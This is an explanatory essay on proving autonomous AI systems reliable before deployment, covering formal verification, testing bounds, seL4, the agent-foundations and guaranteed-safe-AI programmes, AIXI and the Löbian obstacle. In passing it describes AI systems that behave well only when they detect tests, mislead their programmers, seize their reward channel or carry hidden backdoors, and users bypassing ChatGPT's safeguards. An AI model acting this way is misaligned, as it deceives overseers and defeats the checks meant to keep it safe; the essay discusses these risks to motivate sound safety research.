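# Proving Autonomous AI Systems Reliable Before Deployment: Methods, Arguments and Criticism

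## What does it mean to prove a system reliable before it is used?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property in every case allowed by the model of the system. Engineers have applied it for decades to a small number of critical programs and circuits. Some researchers want a comparable standard for general-purpose AI systems that can act on their own, for example by running code or controlling machinery without a person approving each step. They think such a system should have a theoretical or mathematical case for its reliability before it is used, and that a record of passed tests would not be enough.

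Two research programmes have pursued this aim. The older one, highly reliable agent design, looks for a theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The newer one, guaranteed safe AI, checks an AI system's outputs against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. Both take their standard of evidence from mathematics and computer science, where a proof about a program has a precise meaning and well-known limits.

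### Specification, program and proof

Consider a program that receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the larger. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. Here it needs two clauses:

- the result is at least as large as *a* and at least as large as *b*;
- the result equals *a* or equals *b*.

The implementation is the code that does the work: if *a* is at least *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*.

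The second clause is easy to forget, but the specification is nearly useless without it. A program that added the absolute values of both numbers would always satisfy the first clause. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier (a procedure that checks a program against its specification), gives a more extreme example. If an absolute-value program is only required to return a non-negative result, a program that always returns 0 passes. Course notes in the University of Maryland's *Getting Started with Dafny* show the weak and full specifications side by side for returning the smaller of two numbers.

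The proof for the larger-number program has two cases. If *a* is at least *b*, the program returns *a*, which equals one of the inputs and is at least as large as both. If *a* is less than *b*, the program returns *b*, which meets the same two conditions. Every pair of whole numbers falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers all of the infinitely many pairs.

A tester instead picks some pairs, runs the program on them and checks the answers. If each input is a 32-bit number, the usual size in many programming languages, there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years. A program that is wrong on a single pair would almost certainly pass any realistic set of tests, but the proof would fail in one of its two cases.

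Proofs about real programs run to thousands of steps, and both people and software make mistakes in them. Verification researchers therefore separate finding a proof from checking it. The finished proof, called a proof certificate, is detailed enough for a small, simple program to check each step against fixed rules of logic. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, in which people write proofs for a machine to check, work this way. Because the program checks every step, nobody has to trust the author of a proof, and the author can even be an AI system.

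### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks its specification, and complete if it accepts every program that meets its specification. Verifiers for general-purpose programming languages are usually sound but not complete. The Dafny guide warns that the tool may reject a program because the code is wrong or because the verifier is not "clever" enough to find the proof, and that it can be difficult to tell which.

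For safety, unsoundness is a much more serious flaw than incompleteness, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous system. An incomplete verifier slows engineers down, since they must rewrite good code or supply extra hints.

Soundness matters for models too. A model is a sound over-approximation if it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If nothing goes wrong in such a model, nothing goes wrong in reality either. Some safe systems will again fail to be certified, because the model includes dangers that do not exist.

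### How much a clean test record shows

Testing can still give a statistical upper bound on a system's failure rate. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Statisticians commonly rule out values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, or *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *N* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*N*.

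If a car drives a million miles without failing, its failure rate is, at 95% confidence, below about three per million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave the newer programme its name, concludes from the same example that the rate is probably below one per million. That holds only at about 63% confidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still drive a million miles without failing about 37% of the time.

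The bound shrinks slowly, so bounding the rate of rare, serious failures takes a great deal of testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, took the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to drive the same total distance, and engineers who change the software partway through have to argue that the earlier miles still count.

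The calculation also holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, in which case the million clean miles would no longer reflect the conditions the cars face. An opponent who searches for an input that causes failure violates the assumption more thoroughly, because the inputs he chooses are not a random sample. A proof avoids this weakness because it covers all inputs, including rare and hostile ones, but it depends on the accuracy of its model.

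### What a proof takes for granted

The larger-number program shows how a model can fail. One way to write it is to subtract *b* from *a* and return *a* if the difference is positive and *b* otherwise. This is easy to prove correct for the whole numbers of mathematics, but a signed 32-bit number can go no higher than about 2.1 billion. If *a* is 2 billion and *b* is minus 2 billion, the difference is 4 billion, which does not fit. On typical hardware it wraps round to a negative number, and the program returns *b*, the smaller input. The proof is valid, but it applies only to numbers without an upper limit, which the machine does not have.

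People who use verified software have to ask what the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), kirancodes described testing a file-compression library that came with proofs in Lean. The tests used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. More than 105 million runs produced no memory fault in the verified code, but they exposed a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program relies. They also exposed a crash in the part of the library that reads archive files, which had no proofs. These results are encouraging evidence for verification and show some of its limits, but fuzzing one library cannot establish how often such gaps occur elsewhere.

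Relying on a machine-checked proof also assumes that the checker works. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a fault that let a malicious program make the core checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one (Lean, 2026). A separately written checker did not share the fault, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that an attacker could combine it with an unrelated bug in that second checker. The Lean manual now recommends using several independent checkers when someone might be trying to deceive the reader, which includes any case where an AI wrote the proof and nobody has reviewed it. Even then, the manual warns, Lean cannot establish that the proved statement is the one people meant.

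### Verified software and hardware before AI wrote proofs

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification allows. This specification describes the effect of each request to the kernel without saying how the code achieves it. One proof connected the specification to a detailed executable design, and another connected that design to the C code. If the proofs' assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or fail on a malformed request.

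The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues expected that verifying a similar kernel would take only six. The proof script had 200,000 lines, about 23 for every line of C. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. A new feature could affect many of them at once, and one change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify. For developers who revise their software every few weeks, that person-year is arguably more discouraging than the original 20.

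Early use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct, and they acknowledged that the specification might not describe what users expect. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extended the proof down to the binary code that the processor runs, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The proof still depended on the assumptions about hardware and assembly code.

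Chip makers took up verification because of an error discovered in 1994 in Intel's Pentium processor, which gave wrong answers for certain divisions. *Formal Verification in Industry* (Harrison, 2002) gives the cost as 500 million US dollars. Arithmetic is well suited to proof because there are far too many possible inputs to test, while the correct answer has a short mathematical definition. Intel's engineers mostly use symbolic simulation, which runs a model of the circuit on symbols that each stand for a set of values, so one run covers the same cases as a great many ordinary runs.

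Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues reported in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that formal verification, previously only a supplement to testing, had become the primary way of validating the Core i7's core execution unit. By 2021 such verification had been standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Kama and Kaivola, 2021). Kama and Kaivola applied the method to a new question, whether data could leak out of the execution unit, and found previously unknown potential leaks. Years of proofs about correct arithmetic had not ruled these out, because secrecy is a different property from correctness and needs its own specification.

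In both successes, engineers could write down the desired behaviour in full, and the seL4 team designed the kernel from the start so that a proof would be feasible. A general-purpose AI system has neither advantage by default, and the two research programmes respond to that difficulty differently.

### The two programmes

Highly reliable agent design began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that for AI systems more capable than people, it is not enough to test a system extensively and feel that it will keep working. Designers should also understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why it can be expected to solve it. Their model was computer chess, where Claude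 Shannon in 1950 described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but programmers could use his description to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. They left program verification out of the agenda, mainly because many researchers were already working on it.

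Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, gave guaranteed safe AI its name in 2024. The term covers several proposals that members of the group had published since 2020, including Christian Szegedy's work on translating mathematics into formal language and a 2023 plan by Tegmark and Omohundro for provably safe systems. The shared idea is to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee, which may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

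The two programmes differ mainly in what their designers need to understand. Highly reliable agent design seeks a theory of the agent itself, so that its designers know why its reasoning can be relied on in situations they never foresaw. Guaranteed safe AI does not require such a theory. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach does not depend on how the AI was built, and that a guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the system's inner workings. The guarantee depends instead on having a world model and a specification good enough to evaluate whatever the agent proposes.

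## Why would reliability have to be designed in from the start?

Most software becomes reliable gradually, as people find faults after release and developers fix them. Supporters of both research programmes expect this process to fail for sufficiently capable AI systems, but they give different reasons, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. The case for highly reliable agent design starts from how little anyone understands about sound reasoning, while the case for guaranteed safe AI starts from what tests miss.

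### One design that engineers can vouch for

Yudkowsky (2006) made an early version of the agent-theory case in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He started from the computer science result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they keep to designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer who promises that a bridge will carry 30 tons needs only one design that she knows will do so, not a way to predict how every possible structure would behave. She can also add a safety margin instead of calculating the exact limit.

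Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers might keep adding algorithms that happened to work until the whole system became intelligent, then trust it to be friendly without knowing why it should be. He thought the danger lay in mistakenly believing the system was safe, and did not think the researchers' ignorance would be fatal if they recognized it.

The chapter brings in proof for a narrower purpose, to protect the goals of an AI system that can rewrite its own code and might damage them by accident. Yudkowsky pointed out that chip makers cannot patch 155 million transistors after a sale, so they use proofs that people guide and machines check. Such a proof, he wrote, is as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten. An AI system that verified its own changes this way might stay "knowably stable in its goals" through many rewrites. He offered this as one possible method and did not develop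 it.

He later explained why so much rigour might be necessary. If each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million and there are a billion rewrites, that chance is about e^−1000, effectively zero. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per rewrite, and by the 3/*N* rule a tester would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to show it. The calculation assumes that no later rewrite repairs an earlier error and that nobody inspects the system along the way, so it applies best to very fast self-improvement without human checks.

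### Dewey's three premises and Soares's corrections

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to pin the case down in 2017. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours on it, found the detailed versions unpersuasive and fell back on a simple one with three premises:

1. Advanced AI systems will affect the world enormously, and people may have no chance to intervene once some of these systems become capable enough.
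2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to give the system aims that lead to catastrophe.

If all three hold, designers without such an account are likely to cause a catastrophe, so they should develop one first. The argument does not depend on any particular failure. Dewey compared the programme to basic science, such as Faraday's and Maxwell's work on electromagnetism, which uncovered truths nobody could have predicted. He agreed with parts of the argument but thought the programme was unlikely to be very helpful.

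The premise about intervention originally relied on a hard takeoff, in which an AI system improves too quickly for people to react. Goertzel reconstructed the reasoning in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, which uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's former name. In his reconstruction, an advanced AI system without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably undergo a hard takeoff, and most of the minds that could result would be a poor match for human values. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* suggests that a mathematically designed system would not be the only safe option unless a hard takeoff were nearly certain. It adds that a proof of friendliness could be wrong. If abilities grow slowly, developers can watch weaker systems fail and apply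 what they learn to stronger ones.

A developer can also lose the chance to intervene because of a leak. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) recall in *Provably safe systems* that Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, and within a week someone had leaked its weights, the numbers that determine how a trained network behaves. Nobody can patch or recall the leaked copies. The premise is therefore credible for any system that circulates freely, even without a hard takeoff. It is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can retrain it or switch it off, at least until the system becomes able to prevent that.

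Soares and Fallenstein supported the premise about mistakes with an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by mutation and selection, to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a warning that a powerful search can exploit parts of the world that its designers left out of their model. The example also poses a problem for anyone who relies on proof, because a proof about an idealised circuit board would have left out the radio signals too. The experimenters discovered the trick by examining real hardware.

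Careful thinkers can also make confident errors when they lack the right concepts. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued that no machine could play chess because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. A person was indeed hiding inside the Turk, but Poe was wrong about machines in general. Soares and Fallenstein used his essay to show how much Shannon's account of ideal play later added.

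They also admitted that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them. They worried that this would happen with AI, and that poorly understood methods would be enough to make a system capable but not enough to make it safe. AI systems have since become capable without such a theory, and developers cannot fully explain how today's leading systems reason. The designers of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, understood its search procedure and how it trained against itself, but not the calculations its network used to judge a move. If a system forms plans inside a network like that, its designers cannot determine its goals just by inspecting the network. Whether they can make it safe anyway is still in dispute.

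Replying to Dewey, Nate Soares called the summary decent but reworded its premise about minor mistakes. In his version, many choices that look small early in the design can make the finished system extremely difficult to align with its operators' intentions. He gave the example of the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies text until it reaches a zero can run past the space available, and this has been a major source of security holes for decades.

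Soares also made clear that the programme does not require an advanced AI system's code to be free of bugs or literally proven safe to be worth running. He expected any large software product to contain plenty of trivial flaws. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that does not work. Another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. He expected a careful team to fail by getting stuck, either because it could not build the system or because it could see the misalignment but not fix it in a reasonable time.

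The corrections make the argument more plausible but less sweeping. If most serious flaws become visible before release, developers can learn from them and need theory mainly for errors that stay hidden or are too fundamental to fix. Soares thought researchers could already foresee some hidden errors. A system's objective might match what its designers want while it is weak but diverge as it grows stronger, and a system that models its programmers might have an incentive to mislead them. His most direct reason for designing reliability in from the start is that he expected it to be particularly hard to aim a system's reasoning at the right problem late in development.

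### Four versions of the case

Supporters and critics of the programme have often argued about different claims. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four of these claims.

| Version | Claim | What the research must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research helps with some safety problems | Useful insights |
| Deconfusion | Nobody can align advanced AI while concepts such as agency remain confused | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory |
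| Precise specification | Designers need a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | A theory that covers at least one aligned system |
| Prediction | Researchers need a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | A theory that covers every system |

Incidental utility is the easiest version to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer this research to other safety work. Anyone who holds any other version must also accept that this research is the most important kind of safety work and that alignment is impossible without it.

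Researchers at the institute have mostly argued for deconfusion. Yudkowsky compared aligning AI without it to building a Moon rocket before the invention of calculus. Critics doubt that clearer concepts would be enough. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two levels of theory or engineering on top of it, as they can with much of physics, and imprecise if it supports at most one. The safety researcher Rohin Shah expects the institute's theories to remain imprecise, which would leave too many uncertain steps between them and a working AI system. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, has objected that work on machine learning also clears up confusion.

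Rice and Manheim use logical notation to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the AI system *x* will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes *P*(*x*) true for some system, written ∃*x* *P*(*x*). Prediction requires a theory that makes it true for every system, written ∀*x* *P*(*x*), including systems that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands. Yudkowsky's bridge engineer needs only the first claim, which is easier to establish but helps only if developers build the system that the theory describes rather than one that is cheaper or ready sooner.

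Abram Demski, a researcher at the institute, drew the distinction. He expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at the institute who defended the prediction version, although critics sometimes attributed it to the institute's researchers. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, does defend it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists make predictions that would be hopeless to work out from the behaviour of individual particles.

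Wei Dai has argued that research on decision theory helps people understand how an AI system's decision procedure might fail. But he has also warned that it could speed up the development of powerful AI and leave less time to make it safe, and he gave this as a reason for stopping his own work in the field.

Rice and Manheim summarise what would make the programme promising as a Boolean expression, a combination of true-or-false statements joined by "and" and "or". All of the following must be true:

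- AI safety matters;
- safety research on machine learning is not promising;
- an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AI, *or* researchers can find a precise theory and use it to align AI, *or* researchers can find a precise theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

The "or" gives supporters several ways to be right about theory, but the "and" makes the whole case depend on researchers being unable to make machine learning safe by other means. If they can, agent theory may still be useful but is no longer indispensable. Guaranteed safe AI, which did not yet have its name in 2022, is another rival to agent theory. The expression is also slightly too favorable to prediction. It requires that researchers can use a precise theory to align AI but sets no such condition for a predictive theory, although Rice and Manheim acknowledge elsewhere that critics could raise the same doubt about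 both.

### What tests leave out

The case for guaranteed safe AI does not depend on any view of how minds work. Dalrymple and colleagues and Tegmark and Omohundro rely on roughly these premises:

1. Some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear power plants, and their developers should have to show that they are safe before using them.
2. The evidence must justify high confidence even when opponents attack the system and conditions change.
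3. Tests alone cannot provide such evidence.

They conclude that developers also need an argument based on a model of the system and its surroundings. This conclusion depends mostly on the premise about tests.

Even thorough testing can miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Failures are even harder to detect when someone has deliberately planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret input triggers. Cryptographic methods can make a backdoor extremely difficult to find without the trigger.

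A low failure rate is less reassuring when someone is trying to make the system fail. If one input in a billion makes a system misbehave, ordinary users will seldom come across it, but an attacker needs to find it only once and can then repeat it. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a "security mindset", in which designers assume that a capable adversary, possibly another AI system, is searching for weaknesses. They cite a theoretical paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, which concludes that training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it leaves a model open to hostile prompts.

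A system might also recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it detects them. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, since the 3/*N* bound would apply only to the system's behaviour under test. Even without deception, conditions change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should expect such changes, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

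Testers can partly address some of these problems by attacking their own systems or running simulations with randomly varied conditions. They can also combine tests with knowledge of a system's structure. Suppose a car's camera and its laser sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. By the 3/*N* rule, an engineer could establish each sensor's rate with about 3,000 failure-free trials, while testing the pair together would take about three million. But independence is a strong assumption, because fog may blind both sensors at once.

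Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to use such methods alongside formal guarantees. They allow a safety case to rest on experiments, theory or both, so long as it gives a quantitative guarantee. They object to relying on tests without a model that explains why the results should carry over to real use.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that a system without a safety proof must be breakable. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorem. It establishes that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they reason, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may well find it.

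This argument is sound for a machine that the axioms describe completely, because a prover could in principle examine every state. In practice there are far too many states to examine. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so an engineer who has failed to find a proof usually cannot tell whether one exists. Even if a violation exists, an adversary may not find it. A lucky guess would open any password-protected account, but a long random password is safe in practice because nobody can try enough guesses. The theorem gives designers a good reason to want a proof, but it does not show that every unproved system will be compromised.

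Tegmark and Omohundro also write, "Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence." This is too strong, because a clean test record lowers the failure rate one can reasonably expect. Their more careful statement, that passing evaluations is necessary but not sufficient for safety, is easier to defend.

### Bridges, aircraft and medicines

Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges to support their demand for theory. They write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

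The two figures come from separate works, by McCullough and by Cook, and are not strictly comparable. The older one concerns newly built bridges, while the modern one is a general rate per decade. "Within the decade" is also ambiguous. If it means before 1880, a bridge built in 1879 had only about a year to fall, and the rate over a full ten years would probably have been higher than 25%. The ratio is therefore safer to treat as a rough indication. The figures also can't show how much of the improvement came from theory, because over the same period builders replaced wood and iron with steel, governments introduced design codes, and inspectors began checking existing bridges.

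The history of bridge engineering supports calculating whether a structure will stand before people cross it. But bridge engineers calculate with safety margins and do not produce machine-checked proofs, so the history is better evidence for theory in general than for formal verification. Engineers also learned much of their theory from collapses. Soares and Fallenstein would answer that the stakes with advanced AI are too high to learn this way, so the question is again whether people could intervene after a failure. Another difference is that an attacker would search for a system's weakest point, which wind and traffic do not do to a bridge.

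Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices are a better precedent for deciding who has to produce the evidence. Their makers must meet strict certification rules, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same required of developers whose AI systems exceed some threshold of risk or capability. Each developer would have to state the assumptions behind its safety claim so that regulators and the public could challenge them. Society could also set a risk curve, which would limit how often accidents of each size may happen in a year. Tegmark and Omohundro make a similar comparison with medicines, which a company may sell only after convincing experts at an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration. In their version, enforcement would be automatic because powerful hardware would not run any program that lacked a proof of compliance.

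Regulators can demand evidence of safety in advance, as they do for drugs and aircraft, but most of that evidence is not proof. Drug companies rely on clinical trials, which are statistical tests on samples of patients, and aircraft makers combine engineering analysis with tests on the ground and in the air. Soares and Fallenstein mention that engineers often use formal methods for autopilot software, but an autopilot has a narrow job that engineers can describe in detail.

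Dalrymple and colleagues add an economic reason for building verification into AI development. A developer who relies on thorough testing has to pay for it again with every new system, and so always has an incentive to test less. Once good specifications and verification methods exist, developers could reuse them to check each new system at a much lower cost. The saving depends on how much of the earlier verification still applies after a system changes, and even a small change to the seL4 kernel could be costly to re-verify.

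## What would a theory of reliable agents have to explain, and how much has been found?

Shannon's description of ideal chess gave programmers something definite to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein asked for an equivalent for general intelligence. One candidate was AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical agent that learns about an unknown world and acts in it to collect as much reward as possible. A large share of the programme's research problems come from AIXI's faults.

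### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it chooses an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program *q* that could be producing the observations and rewards in response to its actions. A program that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(*q*). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for most. For any complete history up to a final step *m*, the total weight of the programs that fit it is

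*M* = Σ 2^−ℓ(*q*), over every *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

where *U* is a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. At step *k*, AIXI chooses

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *M*

Each "max" picks the best action available at one step, and the Σ after it sums over the observations and rewards that might follow. AIXI looks ahead to the last step, assumes it will choose the best action each time along the way, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

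Suppose that only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen. Under a 10-bit program, pressing the left button brings a reward, and under a 12-bit program, pressing the right one does. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the other, so AIXI gives the left button an 80% chance of bringing a reward and presses it. If no reward comes, AIXI rules out the 10-bit program and presses the right button from then on.

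Nobody can build AIXI, because computing *M* would require knowing which of infinitely many programs ever produce the right output, and no algorithm can determine that in general. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) accept in *Embedded Agency* that a model can be instructive even if no machine can run it. Their main objection is that AIXI does well only by being far larger than the world it acts in. They compare it to a man called Alexei playing a video game, who sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Nothing in the game can touch his brain. A real AI system is more like Emmy, a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts.

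AIXI has no accurate hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI, because a program can compute or at least approximate all of its hypotheses but not AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to two AIXI agents that meet. Each is part of the other's environment, so neither agent's hypotheses include its true environment. AIXI also treats its own way of choosing actions as fixed. It can learn that an action ends the flow of rewards, but it cannot represent an action that rewrites its own program.

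Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI's predictions keep one guarantee even if the true world is missing from the list. Its total prediction error exceeds that of any program on the list by at most that program's length in bits. But its beliefs may swing back and forth for ever, and its estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong. The existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume that the true world is on the list.

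Soares and Fallenstein also objected to AIXI's reward. AIXI maximises a number that arrives through an input channel, and a very capable agent of this kind would probably seize control of the channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They wanted to score agents on what happens in the world, but found even a simple goal hard to state. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. AIXI models the world as a program, and nothing in the program is labelled "carbon". If the agent later finds that quantum physics describes the world better than its atomic model did, somebody has to decide what the goal now refers to. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification and listed it as unsolved.

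Demski and Garrabrant divide the task of describing an agent like Emmy into four overlapping problems:

- **Embedded world-models:** how can an agent represent a world that is larger than itself and includes it?
- **Robust delegation:** how can an agent create, or turn into, something more intelligent that still pursues the original goals?
- **Decision theory:** how can an agent compare its options when its own choice is one more fact about the world?
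- **Subsystem alignment:** how can an agent keep its own parts from working towards different ends?

### Agents that can model each other

Some of the clearest progress has been on world-models. If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither calculation ends. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem with reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. Normally an oracle cannot answer questions about machines that use it, because somebody could build a machine that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. A reflective oracle answers at random in exactly those cases, as a rock-paper-scissors player might do to avoid being predicted.

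With such an oracle, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds with other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They cite a later proof that a program can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely as it runs, a better result than anyone has proved for the original AIXI. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power. They consider this a serious limitation and say it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

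Wyeth and Hutter also analysed a more direct repair, called joint AIXI. This agent predicts its own actions and the world's responses as a single sequence, so it treats its choices like any other events. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on the simplest world they could define, where the response always equals the action just taken. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct responses falls to zero.

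The failure depends partly on the predictor leaving some probability unassigned, because a program may stop producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic world, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether this extends to worlds that involve chance. They also chose the bad sequences as an adversary would, and joint AIXI might never produce one through its own choices.

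### Trust in a successor

An AI system that can rewrite its code has to judge a successor more capable than itself. It has to reason about the successor's behaviour in general terms, because a system that could work out what the successor would do in every situation would already be as capable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own.

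Researchers studied the problem first in formal logic, since engineers turn to logic when they need very high confidence. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in some theory T, that the action is safe. T might consist of the standard axioms of arithmetic plus a description of the world. A is considering whether to build agent B, which thinks faster but follows the same rule. A would like to argue:

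1. B takes an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe.
2. If T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. Therefore every action B takes is safe.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's code. Although A already relies on T for its own actions, it has to prove step 2 *within* T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits when it can do so. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □*P* → *P*, where □*P* means "T proves *P*", then T proves *P*. In other words, T can prove "if T proves *P*, then *P* is true" only if it can already prove *P*.

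The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence *L*, constructed to be equivalent to "if T proves *L*, then *P*". If T proves *L*, it can also prove that it does, and the two together yield a proof of *P*. T can formalize this argument, so it proves □*L* → □*P*. If T also proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves □*L* → *P*, which is equivalent to *L*. T therefore proves *L* and, by the first argument, also proves *P*.

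Let *P* be "*b* is safe". To complete the argument for B, T must prove □*P* → *P* for every action *b* that B could take. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that all of those actions are safe, however destructive, so A's safety test would approve everything. If T is sound and at least one action is dangerous, A therefore cannot prove step 2 in general. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. A can prove individual cases, but only for actions that T already proves safe, and finding those proofs is the work A was meant to delegate to B.

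An agent can still trust a theory weaker than its own. Suppose T₁ consists of a theory T₀ plus, for every statement *P*, the axiom "if T₀ proves *P*, then *P*". T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁ to T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because step 2 is now an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor this way.

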